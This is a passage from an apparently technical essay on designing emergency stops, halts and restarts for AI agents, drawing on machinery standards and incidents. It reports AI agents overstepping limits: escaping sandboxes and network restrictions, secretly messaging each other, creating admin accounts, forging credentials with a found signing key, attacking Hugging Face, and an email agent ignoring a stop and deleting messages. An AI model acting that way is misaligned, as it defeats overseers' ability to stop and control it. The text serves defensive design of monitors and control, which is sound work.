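After some stops, the safest condition is the one before the task began. If the completed steps are already permanent, the agent program needs a compensating action for each, meaning a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one as far as possible. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method in *Sagas* (1987). If a task has completed steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ when it stops, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

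*C*ₖ, *C*ₖ₋₁, …, *C*₁.

For the invoice, *C*₂ is a request for the supplier to return the money, and *C*₁ removes the mark from the ledger. The supplier may refuse or take a week. If the agent has also emailed the supplier, it can only send a correction. A designer should therefore put the steps that are hardest to reverse as late as possible. Compensating actions also need credentials, which is another reason to avoid a category 0 stop for this kind of work.

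Edward Chang and Longling Geng adapted the method to teams of language-model agents in *SagaLLM* (2025). Their system saves checkpoints, uses separate agents to check the work, and runs compensating actions when a plan fails. Language models work out much of the recovery procedure, so developers have less of it to write by hand. Relying on the models this way is reasonable when a flight booking falls through, but less so when someone has stopped the agents because their judgement was poor.

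Another approach is to restore the earlier state directly. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. If an attempted repair makes the service worse, the system undoes it and tries again. On two sets of test problems, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. Undo can therefore make agents more effective as well as safer, but these agents mostly change settings that software can change back, and a bank transfer can't be reversed that way.

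Restoring a backup can erase valid work along with the damage. If an agent damages a database at noon and staff restore the eleven o'clock copy, they lose every order customers placed in between. With a record of each change the agent made, staff can undo only those changes, provided nobody has since built on them.

#### Making every stopping point safe

Sometimes a designer can arrange the steps so that there is little to undo. Suppose an agent has to convert customers' telephone numbers to a new format. If it overwrote the old numbers one by one and stopped halfway, it would leave a mixture of formats, and software that expects only one format might fail.

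The agent could instead add a new column to the database, copy the converted numbers into it, and delete the old column only after a person has checked the result. The company's software would keep using the old column until then. Deleting the old column is the only dangerous step, and someone else could do it. A category 0 stop during the first two steps would leave some unused data behind but no broken records, so the agent would need no clean-up credentials.

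### Stopped but not secured

Many systems are still dangerous after the main activity has stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with stopping machines and AI, contrasts an escalator, which has a simple stop, with a process plant, which needs a "sequenced" shutdown.

In some reactors, chemicals give off heat as they combine. Cutting the power to the whole plant would stop the cooling pump and the stirrer while the chemicals already in the tank went on reacting, and the temperature could rise until the tank burst. In an orderly shutdown, the operators first close the valves that feed in fresh chemicals, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction has died down, and only then switch off the rest.

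A team of agents may also need to be stopped in a particular order. If one agent assigns tasks to twenty others, halting the others first may only prompt it to start replacements. The stop should begin with the agent assigning the tasks, then block new tool calls, either cancel actions in progress or let them finish, and finally remove the credentials. During an attack, stopping quickly may matter more than following this order.

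The European Union's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Perez notes that such requirements rarely define that state. Of the forty AI governance instruments in the survey, only seven had binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified what a stop must preserve. For now, designers have to define the safe state of their own systems.

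The railway disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows what can happen when a stopped system depends on something that is still running. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the town. He set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running, which maintained air pressure in the locomotives' brakes. He tested the hand brakes with those air brakes still on, so he could not tell that the hand brakes alone were too weak to hold the train.

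Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put it out and shut down the engine, as the railway's instructions required. Air slowly leaked from the brakes, and about an hour later the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre at about 65 miles an hour, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded that the train had needed at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly 26. Shutting down the burning engine was sensible in itself, but it removed the power that was holding the train in place.

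A halted agent can leave similar dangers behind. Suppose an agent switches off a bank's fraud alerts so that a large batch of corrections won't trigger them, and plans to switch them back on at the end. If someone halts it halfway, the alerts stay off. The designer should make such changes expire by themselves. An agent that needs the alerts off for ten minutes should only be able to request a ten-minute suspension, so that they come back on even if nobody knows it turned them off.

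## Building an emergency stop for agents

Once a designer has defined a safe state for an agent, someone still has to notice when something is wrong and trigger the stop, and the stop has to work whatever the agent is doing. ISO 13850 lists what a machine's emergency stop must do for the person who presses it, and most of its requirements can go into a specification for agents with little change. Before applying them, the designer has to decide what the button should act on.

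### Why a message to the agent is not a stop

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, posted that she had asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to delete, but to wait for her approval. It started deleting messages anyway. She wrote that she used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that the program condensed the earlier conversation to save space and lost her instruction to wait.

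The story rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, but the weakness it describes exists in any agent that treats "stop" as ordinary conversation, because the message just becomes more text in the model's input. For the agent to stop, its program has to pass the message on promptly, and some programs wait until the current task has finished. The model then has to prioritize the message over the task and generate no further tool calls. A designer can make this likely but can't guarantee it, and it is least likely when the model is already ignoring instructions.

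The agent program is easier to control because it is conventional software, and nothing happens to the mailbox until it sends the model's request to the mail server. The program can therefore follow a fixed routine:

1. The model generates a request to delete a message.
2. The program reads a halt record, a setting stored where the agent can't change it.
3. If the record shows a halt, the program refuses the request and begins the controlled stop.
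4. If not, the program sends the request to the mail server.

Once the halt record is set, the model could keep generating delete requests without deleting another message. The chat window can even serve as the stop button if the program recognises a reserved command, such as a line containing only "/stop", and sets the halt record without relying on the model.

This routine leaves two gaps. A halt that arrives between steps 2 and 4 comes too late to stop that request, so each agent may make one more call. A single call can also start a long-running process. Coding agents often write a script and have the program run it, and a script that deletes ten thousand files in a loop will keep going after the program has blocked the agent's next request. The program should therefore run such scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it can shut down as a whole.

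### Five places to halt an agent

A company can also halt an agent by stopping the model's generation, revoking the agent's credentials, cutting its network access or stopping the computers it runs on. The times below are rough, because they depend on how the company has built each part.

| Where the halt acts | Takes effect | Covers | Misses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's generation | At the next token or the next request to the model | Every agent that uses that model service, including copies nobody has listed | Scripts already running, and agents that can switch to another model | May cut off other users of the service |
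| Agent program | Before the next tool call | Every agent that the program runs | Scripts outside its sandbox, and agents that have tampered with the program | Few, because the program can still finish and record in-flight actions |
| Credentials | Within seconds, or only when they expire | Everything that uses those credentials, including scripts | Other credentials that the agent has found or created | Breaks other software that shares them, and may prevent clean-up |
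| Network access | Within seconds | Everything inside the blocked network | Damage inside that network, and indirect routes out of it | Cuts off other jobs, and possibly the logs |
| Computing hardware | Seconds to minutes | Everything on those computers | Copies running elsewhere | Stops unrelated work and destroys evidence held in memory |

The range for credentials is wide because outside systems check them in different ways. Some check with the issuer each time that a credential is still valid, so revoking it works almost at once. Others check only the issuer's digital signature and the expiry date, so they keep accepting a revoked credential until it expires, which could be an hour or a year later.

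For most stops, the agent program is the best place to start. It acts before the next call, affects little else, and can still carry out the controlled part of a category 1 stop. Pressing the stop button should also start the timer that withdraws the credentials, in case the program has failed. If an agent may have tampered with the program, cutting the network or the power makes sense because the agent is then a bigger concern than the side effects.

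None of the five can call back an action already under way. But the outside system can refuse further requests, which protects that system's owner even if nobody knows whose agent is making them.

Perez warns that a stop at one point "may leave the activity running elsewhere" and proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each point where someone can halt it. In the AI incidents Perez analyzed where a stop would have been possible but nobody made one, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. A company that buys a stop mechanism has to know where it acts. For example, MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a product called Agent Kill Switch. If such a switch works by blocking calls that pass through the vendor's software, it can't stop an agent that reaches a database directly.

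### Stopping the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop a large group of its agents at almost all of these places. It had been testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to an outside investigation that Perez cites, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

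By late May OpenAI had already learned that some of the models it was testing had used a flaw to get onto the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in without knowing where it came from, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

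OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what responders then had to shut down:

- **Agents and their programs.** They ended six running programs that the agents had created and blocked the evaluation from running at all.
- **Communication.** They disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had been using as a message board.
- **Credentials.** They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.
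- **Network access.** They cut connections out of the research environment and at first denied its workloads all outbound access.
- **Models.** By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models involved, and had locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it.

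On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, staff found one more version from the same family still handling a little traffic and shut it down. Part of that delay was due to the investigation rather than the speed of any switch, but operators can only use a switch to stop workloads they know about.

Removing accounts was also a weaker measure than it looked. On 19 July, agents in a separate test had found a key for signing credentials among material left over from the earlier activity, and had used the key to issue themselves new administrator credentials. While that key worked, they could have replaced any credential that staff revoked. A stop that relies on revoking credentials therefore has to be able to replace the signing key too.

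#### OpenAI's central halt

After the incident, OpenAI began developing tools to halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task. On 9 November 2026 it announced a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system connects every research workload that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the same figure.

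凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's description, explains how the halt works. Monitoring software sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request because it doesn't. The delay occurs because recent results of that check are stored temporarily in a cache, so a job may continue briefly on an out-of-date approval. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

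Control Room therefore acts on the model's generation rather than the agent program. This suits a research environment in which agents have broken into the computers they run on, because an agent that controls its own program still needs the model to generate its next action. It is less useful against a script the agent has already started. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Products for outside customers have separate arrangements.

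### The ISO requirements as a specification

#### A single human action

For agents, the single action that ISO 13850 requires could be pressing a physical button, using a control on a page that staff keep open, or typing one short command. A procedure fails this requirement if someone has to sign in to three consoles, look up an agent's ID or get a colleague's approval. In July, OpenAI's responders had no single action that would have stopped everything they needed to stop.

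An "Are you sure?" confirmation box also fails, because it adds a second action. ISO's alternative is a protective shroud, a collar or similar part that makes a button harder to hit by mistake. The software equivalent might be placing the control well away from the others or making the user hold it down for a second.

ISO typically divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements. For an agent, the input is the button, the processing is the service that sets the halt record, and the output is the check that refuses tool calls. If any of the three fails, the emergency stop no longer works, even if the dashboard shows a red light.

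An automatic halt is useful, but it doesn't meet this requirement. OpenAI's system automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In machinery terms, that is a protective device, like a light curtain. It works when nobody is watching, but only for events its designers anticipated. A person can press a button because something looks wrong, without being able to say what. The automatic halt and the button can share the same processing and output, and probably should, because each automatic halt then tests most of the path the button depends on.

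#### Available at all times

The stop has to work while the model is generating, while the agent program is waiting for a tool, during a software update, and overnight. Checking for a halt only between tasks is not enough, since one task can last for hours. Checking between tool calls is also not enough if the program can do nothing else while a call is running. If a script takes ten minutes and someone presses the stop after one minute, the program won't respond for another nine. A separate supervising process can watch for the halt and end the script.

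A stop that works only at the computer running the agent is little help to a user who is out with only her phone. But a remote stop that relies on the company's ordinary login system will fail if that system is down, perhaps because of something the agent did.

The stop also can't depend on anything the agent could break or alter. During the Hugging Face incident, agents gained administrator control over the cluster of linked computers they were running on, so they could have disabled a stop service there. The stop service should therefore run on separate computers, with administrator accounts that no agent's credentials can open. This matters even for an agent that doesn't tend to resist being stopped, because an agent told to free up disk space could delete the stop service by accident.

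An emergency stop can itself fail, so its designer has to decide what happens when it does. OpenAI built Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room goes down. 凤凰网 reports that output also stops if someone switches it off or tampers with it, and that requests stay blocked until the service returns. A fault in Control Room can therefore halt a lot of harmless research, but the agents never run without a working stop.

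#### Overriding every other function

ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode, and no start command may take effect on the stopped operations until someone resets the stop. Killing the agent program is often not enough to meet this requirement, because companies commonly run important programs under a supervisor program that restarts them after a crash. The supervisor handles an emergency stop like a crash, so it may restart the agent within seconds.

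Other software can also restart an agent's work after a halt. A scheduler may start the next hourly job, a queue may hand the unfinished task to another agent, or a payment system may automatically retry a failed payment. The halt therefore has to be a lasting state that each of these programs checks before it starts or continues anything. It also has to apply in debugging and unattended modes, where engineers may have turned off other checks.

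The stop must leave other protective functions running, just as a machine's emergency stop must leave fire suppression on. These functions may include logs that investigators will need, intruder alerts, and a service that cancels payments in progress. The designer should list them in advance. If one of them is itself an agent, such as one that monitors the network for attacks, it needs its own stop. Otherwise, stopping the payment agents will also shut down the monitoring agent.

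#### A clear span of control

A person at a press can see which machines a button is likely to stop. Someone looking at a dashboard doesn't have that view of where an agent's helpers are running, so the control needs a label that says in plain words what it stops, such as "all billing agents, and everything they have started".

For that label to be true, the system must track what each agent starts. The agent program can tag every job with its own ID number and the ID of the agent that created it. A stop aimed at one agent can then follow these links to its helpers, scripts and scheduled tasks. A stop that ends the agent on the screen but leaves its three helpers running fails the requirement. If an agent can start programs outside this system, as the Hugging Face agents did, the record will be incomplete, so all access to computing resources has to go through the system.

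The span of an emergency stop can also be too wide. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no means of separating users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 returned worldwide only on 1 July, as Perez recounts. Who may give such an order is a legal question, but the stop affected everyone because of a technical limitation.

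The emergency stop should err towards stopping too many agents, because the person pressing it may not know which one is responsible. If one of twenty billing agents is sending wrong invoices, stopping all twenty is quicker than reading their logs. A stop for every agent in the company would also cut off the chatbots talking to customers, so it should be a separate control with a different label. Controls for single agents are useful day to day, when there is time to choose the right one.

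#### No weighing of consequences

Under ISO 13850, the person pressing an emergency stop has to judge whether there is an emergency, but not what the stop will do to a half-finished payment. A stop button labelled "may corrupt records, consult the database team first" does not meet this requirement.

Even without a written warning on the emergency stop, staff will hesitate to press it if doing so throws away a week of expensive computing, and they will hesitate longer if someone has to explain the loss to a manager. Designers can reduce the loss by having jobs save their progress often. Managers have to make it clear that they won't blame anyone for a mistaken stop.

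On 27 June the evaluation kept running because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed the default for some of these decisions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after OpenAI's monitoring detects concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

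The rule fits the ISO requirement in one respect, because the teams have to decide whether the alert is genuine, not whether a pause would be worthwhile. But it is still a procedure for investigating alerts, and half an hour is far too long for an emergency stop. Anyone on those teams should also have a button they can press in the first minute. *Pacing model development* also doesn't describe a technical mechanism that pauses the activity if the teams fail to act, so the rule depends on people following it.

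Pausing an agent before investigating removes more of the pressure. OpenAI has described a monitor for long-running agents that pauses a session and lets the user decide whether to continue. The monitor was a response to cases such as one where a model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox to complete a task. A mistaken pause delays the user by a few minutes, and the agent can do no further damage while it waits.

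### What gets through before the stop

ISO 13850 has no fixed time limit for all machines, so a designer has to work out how much can happen before a stop takes effect. For *N* agents that each make one tool call every *s* seconds, the number of calls in *t* seconds is

*N* × *t* / *s*.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each makes a call every three seconds (an illustrative rate, not an OpenAI figure). In the 35 seconds that Control Room may need, the agents would make about 11,700 calls (1,000 × 35 / 3). The table applies the same rate to other delays.

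| Delay | Tool calls by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 1 second | About 330 |
| 35 seconds | About 11,700 |
| 30 minutes, the longest response under OpenAI's rule | 600,000 |
| 60 minutes, if the alert also takes 30 minutes | 1.2 million |

Control Room's 35-second delay begins only after a person decides to intervene or a monitor triggers the halt. If the alert and the response each took the full 30 minutes, this delay would account for about 1% of the calls the agents made before stopping. Eliminating it would then prevent far fewer calls than cutting the response time to 20 minutes, which would prevent 200,000. If a person presses the button as soon as he sees a problem, or a monitor triggers the halt automatically, the 35 seconds make up most of the delay and are worth reducing.

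Earlier detection takes more computing power. OpenAI monitors its research models in stages, with a lightweight detector at every token and slower systems behind it, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run those models.

The number of calls is a crude measure of harm. Most of the 11,700 might only read files, whereas the PocketOS agent needed just one call to delete a database and its backups. A designer should therefore count dangerous calls separately and limit how fast agents can make them. If the agent program allows each agent one deletion a minute, 1,000 agents can make about 580 deletions in 35 seconds. A limit of two deletions a second for the whole fleet reduces this to 70. Limits like these work before anyone notices a problem, and they give staff more time to notice it.

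### Permission that expires

An emergency stop that works by sending a message fails if the message does not arrive. Cableless machine controls, such as the radio handset an operator uses to steer an overhead crane, have the same problem. If the handset's battery dies or the crane moves out of range, the stop button no longer works. The European Union's Machinery Directive therefore requires a machine under cableless control to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals, including when communication is lost. In effect, the crane runs only while the handset keeps sending it permission.

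An agent system can work in the same way if its permission to act expires unless a control service renews it:

1. The control service issues a signed permission that names the agent, the tools it may use and the time at which the permission ends.
2. The agent program asks for a new permission well before the old one runs out.
3. A gateway, a separate program through which all tool calls pass, checks the permission before each call, using its own clock.
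4. When someone presses the stop, the control service sends an immediate halt message and refuses all further renewals.
5. If the gateway finds no valid permission, it refuses the call, and the agent program begins the controlled stop.

The halt message will normally stop the agents within a second or so. If the message gets lost, the network fails or the control service goes down, the agents stop when their permissions expire. The agents must not have access to the key that signs the permissions, because they could use it to renew their own indefinitely. The agent program should also request renewals without involving the model, because a renewal that depends on the model's own account of its behaviour would not be an independent check.

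Control Room's cache partly resembles this arrangement. A job can continue on an earlier approval for roughly 35 seconds. The software then has to check again, and it denies permission if Control Room doesn't respond.

Choosing how long a permission lasts is a compromise. If a halt message fails just after a renewal, the agents can keep working until the permission expires. The table uses the same illustrative fleet as before and assumes that each agent requests a renewal three times during the life of a permission.

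| Life of the permission | Most calls after a failed halt message | Renewal requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 seconds | 10,000 | 100 |
| 15 minutes | 300,000 | About 3 |

Shorter permissions also cause more false stops. Suppose an agent with a 30-second permission requests a renewal every 10 seconds and stops after three failures in a row. If one request in a hundred fails, and failures are independent, three in a row will occur about once in a million attempts. A fleet of 1,000 agents makes 8.64 million requests a day, so there would be about nine false stops daily. Allowing a fourth failure would reduce this to about one every twelve days, but an unreachable agent could then run for 40 seconds instead of 30.

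Real failures are rarely independent. If the control service is down for five minutes, every agent whose permission lasts 30 seconds will stop, and the company must be able to tolerate that. A crane that stops mid-lift still holds its load, and an agent that loses contact needs an equally safe way to wait. If a company can't accept any interruption, it needs a more reliable control service, for example one that runs in two locations. Longer permissions would reduce interruptions but let agents run longer without a working stop.

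The permission could last longer for some tools than for others. An agent could have one for reading files that lasts an hour and one for deleting them that lasts three seconds. If the control service failed, the agent could keep reading files but would almost immediately lose the ability to delete them. The company would also have to handle a thousand renewals a second only if all its agents were deleting files at the same time.

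Scripts need their own expiry time. A deletion script running inside the company's database doesn't pass through the gateway for each record, so it can keep running after its permission ends. Its sandbox should shut down when the permission ends, and the database should end any operation that exceeds a time limit.

Automatic renewal doesn't stop an agent that everyone has forgotten. Unless someone presses the stop, the control service may keep renewing the agent's permission for months after the project has ended. The low-traffic model that OpenAI found on 29 July shows that large organisations can lose track of what they are running. A second permission, lasting perhaps a week, could require a named person to confirm that the agent is still needed. If that person has left the company and nobody else takes over, the agent stops. People may start confirming without looking, so the request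 should show what the agent did that week and come seldom enough for someone to read it.

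## Resetting and restarting after a stop

After an agent stops, someone has to decide when it may run again. On a machine, resetting the stop and restarting are separate actions.

### Reset and restart on a machine

The red stop button on a press stays down after someone pushes it, which keeps the stop in force. The operator has to twist or pull the button to release it, and the ram still doesn't move until the operator presses "start".

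ISO 12100 allows a reset only at the place where someone gave the stop command, so the operator has to go back to where somebody saw trouble before the machine can run again. If two people press separate stop buttons on a long production line, the line stays stopped until someone has released both.

ISO 14118 (2017) deals with unexpected start-up, meaning any start that endangers people because they aren't expecting it. Causes include a fault in the control system, someone accidentally bumping a start control, gravity pulling down a raised part, and power returning after a failure. A worker who reaches into a press during a power cut could lose a hand when the power returns. If a restart could create a hazard, ISO 12100 therefore requires designers to prevent the machine from restarting by itself when power returns. A common solution is a relay that opens when the power fails and stays open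 until someone presses "start".

An emergency stop does not count as a way to prevent unexpected start-up, according to a note in ISO 13850. Someone else could release the button, and the motor may still have power. When people work inside a machine, the preferred measure in ISO 14118 is isolation, which means cutting off every energy source, locking the switches, and releasing stored energy such as compressed air. In American workplaces, each worker typically hangs a personal padlock on the switch, so the machine can't start until the last worker has finished.

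Engineers repairing a halted agent's environment need similar protection. Besides setting the halt record, they should revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its schedules. Each engineer could also place a named hold that only they can lift. The halt record has to outlast a reboot, so the agent program should keep it in permanent storage and treat a missing or unreadable record as a halt.

The reset page on a dashboard can serve the same purpose as making an operator walk back to a machine to reset it. The page could show the tool calls that led to the stop and the actions the agent left unfinished, so that the person clearing the stop has to look at them.

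### Clearing a halted reply

A chat has no separate start command. The user's next message sets the model going again, and the model generates its answer from everything in the conversation. If a classifier stopped a dangerous procedure at step five and that text is still there, the user can type "go on" and the model may produce step six. Before the next turn, the service should remove:

- the partial reply, including anything still in the hold-back buffer
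- the reasoning the model generated before the reply, which may contain the rest of the procedure
- unfinished tool calls, and any summary or memory note based on the reply
- any web page or document that led to the harmful text, since it may contain planted instructions.

A service loses little by removing a user's request for a poison. In the crisis conversation, it should remove only the model's half-sentence and replace it with a short note, such as "A safety check ended the last reply". If the person's message keeps triggering the classifier, the service can send its prepared message instead.

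Many programs automatically repeat a request that fails, which is sensible after a network error. After a safety stop, a retry gives the model another chance to get harmful text past the classifier, because random sampling makes each attempt different. Suppose the model always complies with a harmful request and the classifier misses 5% of the replies, independently each time. If the program keeps trying until something gets through, the chance of a release within *n* attempts is

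1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of an error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 18.5% over four attempts and 40% over ten. In practice, errors on similar replies tend to coincide and some attempts will end in a harmless refusal, so the increase is usually smaller. But each retry can only add to the risk compared with leaving the reply stopped.

Anthropic's API marks a refusal as a successful response, so code that retries only after errors won't resend the refused request. But a developer can easily cause it to be resent by adding a rule such as "if the reply is incomplete, try again".

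A "regenerate" button at least requires a human action, but the person pressing it may be the one who wants the interrupted instructions. An operator who resets a press too early risks his own hand, whereas this user may endanger someone else. The service could refuse further attempts after two or three stops, though this would also block some people whose harmless questions cause false alarms.

### What can restart an agent

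Schedulers, queues, retries and other things can restart a halted agent's work without anyone deciding to, and each cause needs its own precaution.

| Cause of the restart | How it happens | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | The scheduler starts a new agent at the next set time | Suspend the schedule and discard missed runs |
| Queued task | The queue receives no confirmation that the task is finished and offers it to another agent | Move the task to a holding queue |
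| Retry logic | A program repeats a tool call that failed or timed out | Cancel pending retries |
| Another agent | An agent waiting for the result gives the work to a new helper | Block the task itself, whichever agent takes it up |
| Returning power or network | The server reboots and starts the agent program automatically | Check the halt record during start-up |
| Incoming event | A new email or order triggers the agent | Hold events until someone resets the stop |

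Some schedulers also run every job they missed. If staff halt an hourly billing agent for a weekend, 48 copies of the job may start together on Monday morning.

Restarts by other agents are harder to predict than other restarts. Retry logic repeats the same call, but an agent may look for a different way to finish the task, for example by asking another agent with different credentials. Telling the agent that a person has stopped the task may help, but the gateway that checks tool calls should still enforce the block.

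Expiring permissions create a version of the power-cut problem, because agents that stopped when the control service failed may all request new permissions as soon as it returns. ISO's rule on returning power prohibits a restart only where restarting could create a hazard. By the same reasoning, agents that only read files could resume automatically, while those that delete records would wait for a person. An agent that someone deliberately halted should stay halted whatever its task, so the control service has to record why each agent stopped.

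### A restart procedure

Suppose a billing agent sends 300 invoices with the wrong price before someone halts it. Staff could bring it back in this order:

1. Preserve the logs. Staff copy the conversation, tool calls, model version and settings to storage the agent can't reach, because a restart may overwrite them. If possible, they also save what is in the computer's memory before shutting it down.
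2. Reconcile in-flight actions. Staff compare the agent's log with the email and payment systems to find out which invoices went out and who has paid. This can't wait for the investigation, because customers may already be paying the wrong amount.
3. Find the cause. "The model made a mistake" is not specific enough to fix. Staff might discover that the agent read last year's price list and that no program compared its invoices with the orders.
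4. Fix it. Removing the old price list is better than instructing the model to ignore it, for the same reason that ISO ranks design above warnings.
5. Test the fix. Staff replay the tasks that went wrong, then try new ones.
6. Restart with reduced permissions. The agent might at first draft invoices for a person to send, then send small ones itself.

Replaying old failures is a useful start, and OpenAI did this with new safeguards switched on before redeploying an internal model that had misbehaved. However, a replay covers only the faults that staff already know about, and one clean run is weak evidence that an intermittent fault is gone. If a fault affects one task in 200, an agent that still has the fault has a 37% chance of completing 200 independent test tasks without showing it. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 600 clean tasks.

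Staff should decide before the restart what results would justify each increase in permissions and what would halt the agent again. If they decide later, they may count a week without problems as proof that the agent is safe, because everyone wants the invoices to go out. If nobody has found the cause, the agent should not get its old permissions back, however well it performs in the tests.

### The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

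Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 in response to a US government order, which followed a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

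Anthropic disputed how serious this was. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July. The division of roles resembles the machine rule. The government, which had ordered the stop, gave permission to restart, and Anthropic then restarted the service. Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, so the early limit was on who could use it.

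The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others. Anthropic reports that US government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so it is hard to tell how much the new classifier influenced the government's decision. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The government never published its order or a specific national-security finding, so outsiders can't tell what result would have allowed the models to return, or whether the government had settled on one. Perez describes the return as "a structured reopening" of a kind that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. None of the forty governance instruments in the survey fully specifies when operation may resume.

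### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models after the Hugging Face incident, and did so again in September.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped these models from running in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority for moving to the new, more secure environments.

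The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, although *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) places it in late July. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that the company thought might have critical hacking ability. The Astra jobs could resume only after meeting the new security requirements.

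On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

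OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's two conditions for resuming. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in the network restrictions and do more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on its own system to find weaknesses. The model involved would not resume training. TechSpot reports that OpenAI planned a fresh run with alignment improvements, a sensible precaution because repairing the network does not change what a model has already learned.

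During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Meanwhile, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated.

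These discoveries are good evidence that the testing was serious. But OpenAI had also red-teamed its research environments during the earlier pause, and an agent still got out in September. A promise of "additional" red-teaming doesn't specify how much is enough or what result would keep training stopped. Neither of the two published conditions covered the automatic shutdown, which had failed and let the run continue for hours.

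OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the conditions. In a separate review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but in October the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, as BNN Bloomberg reports.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

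Aviation has a more detailed precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

In August 2020 the FAA published the changes it proposed to require and invited public comments. Its final directive, on 18 November, set out what airlines had to do to each aircraft before it could carry passengers again:

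- install new flight control software that compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly it can push the nose down
- update the cockpit display software and the flight manual
- reroute some of the wiring to the tail
- test the sensors and make a test flight.

Pilots also had to complete new training, including time in a simulator. Lifting the grounding order did not itself put any aircraft back in service. American Airlines flew the first US passenger flight on 29 December, after completing the required work. European and Canadian regulators made their own decisions in January 2021, so an aircraft cleared in the United States still couldn't fly everywhere.

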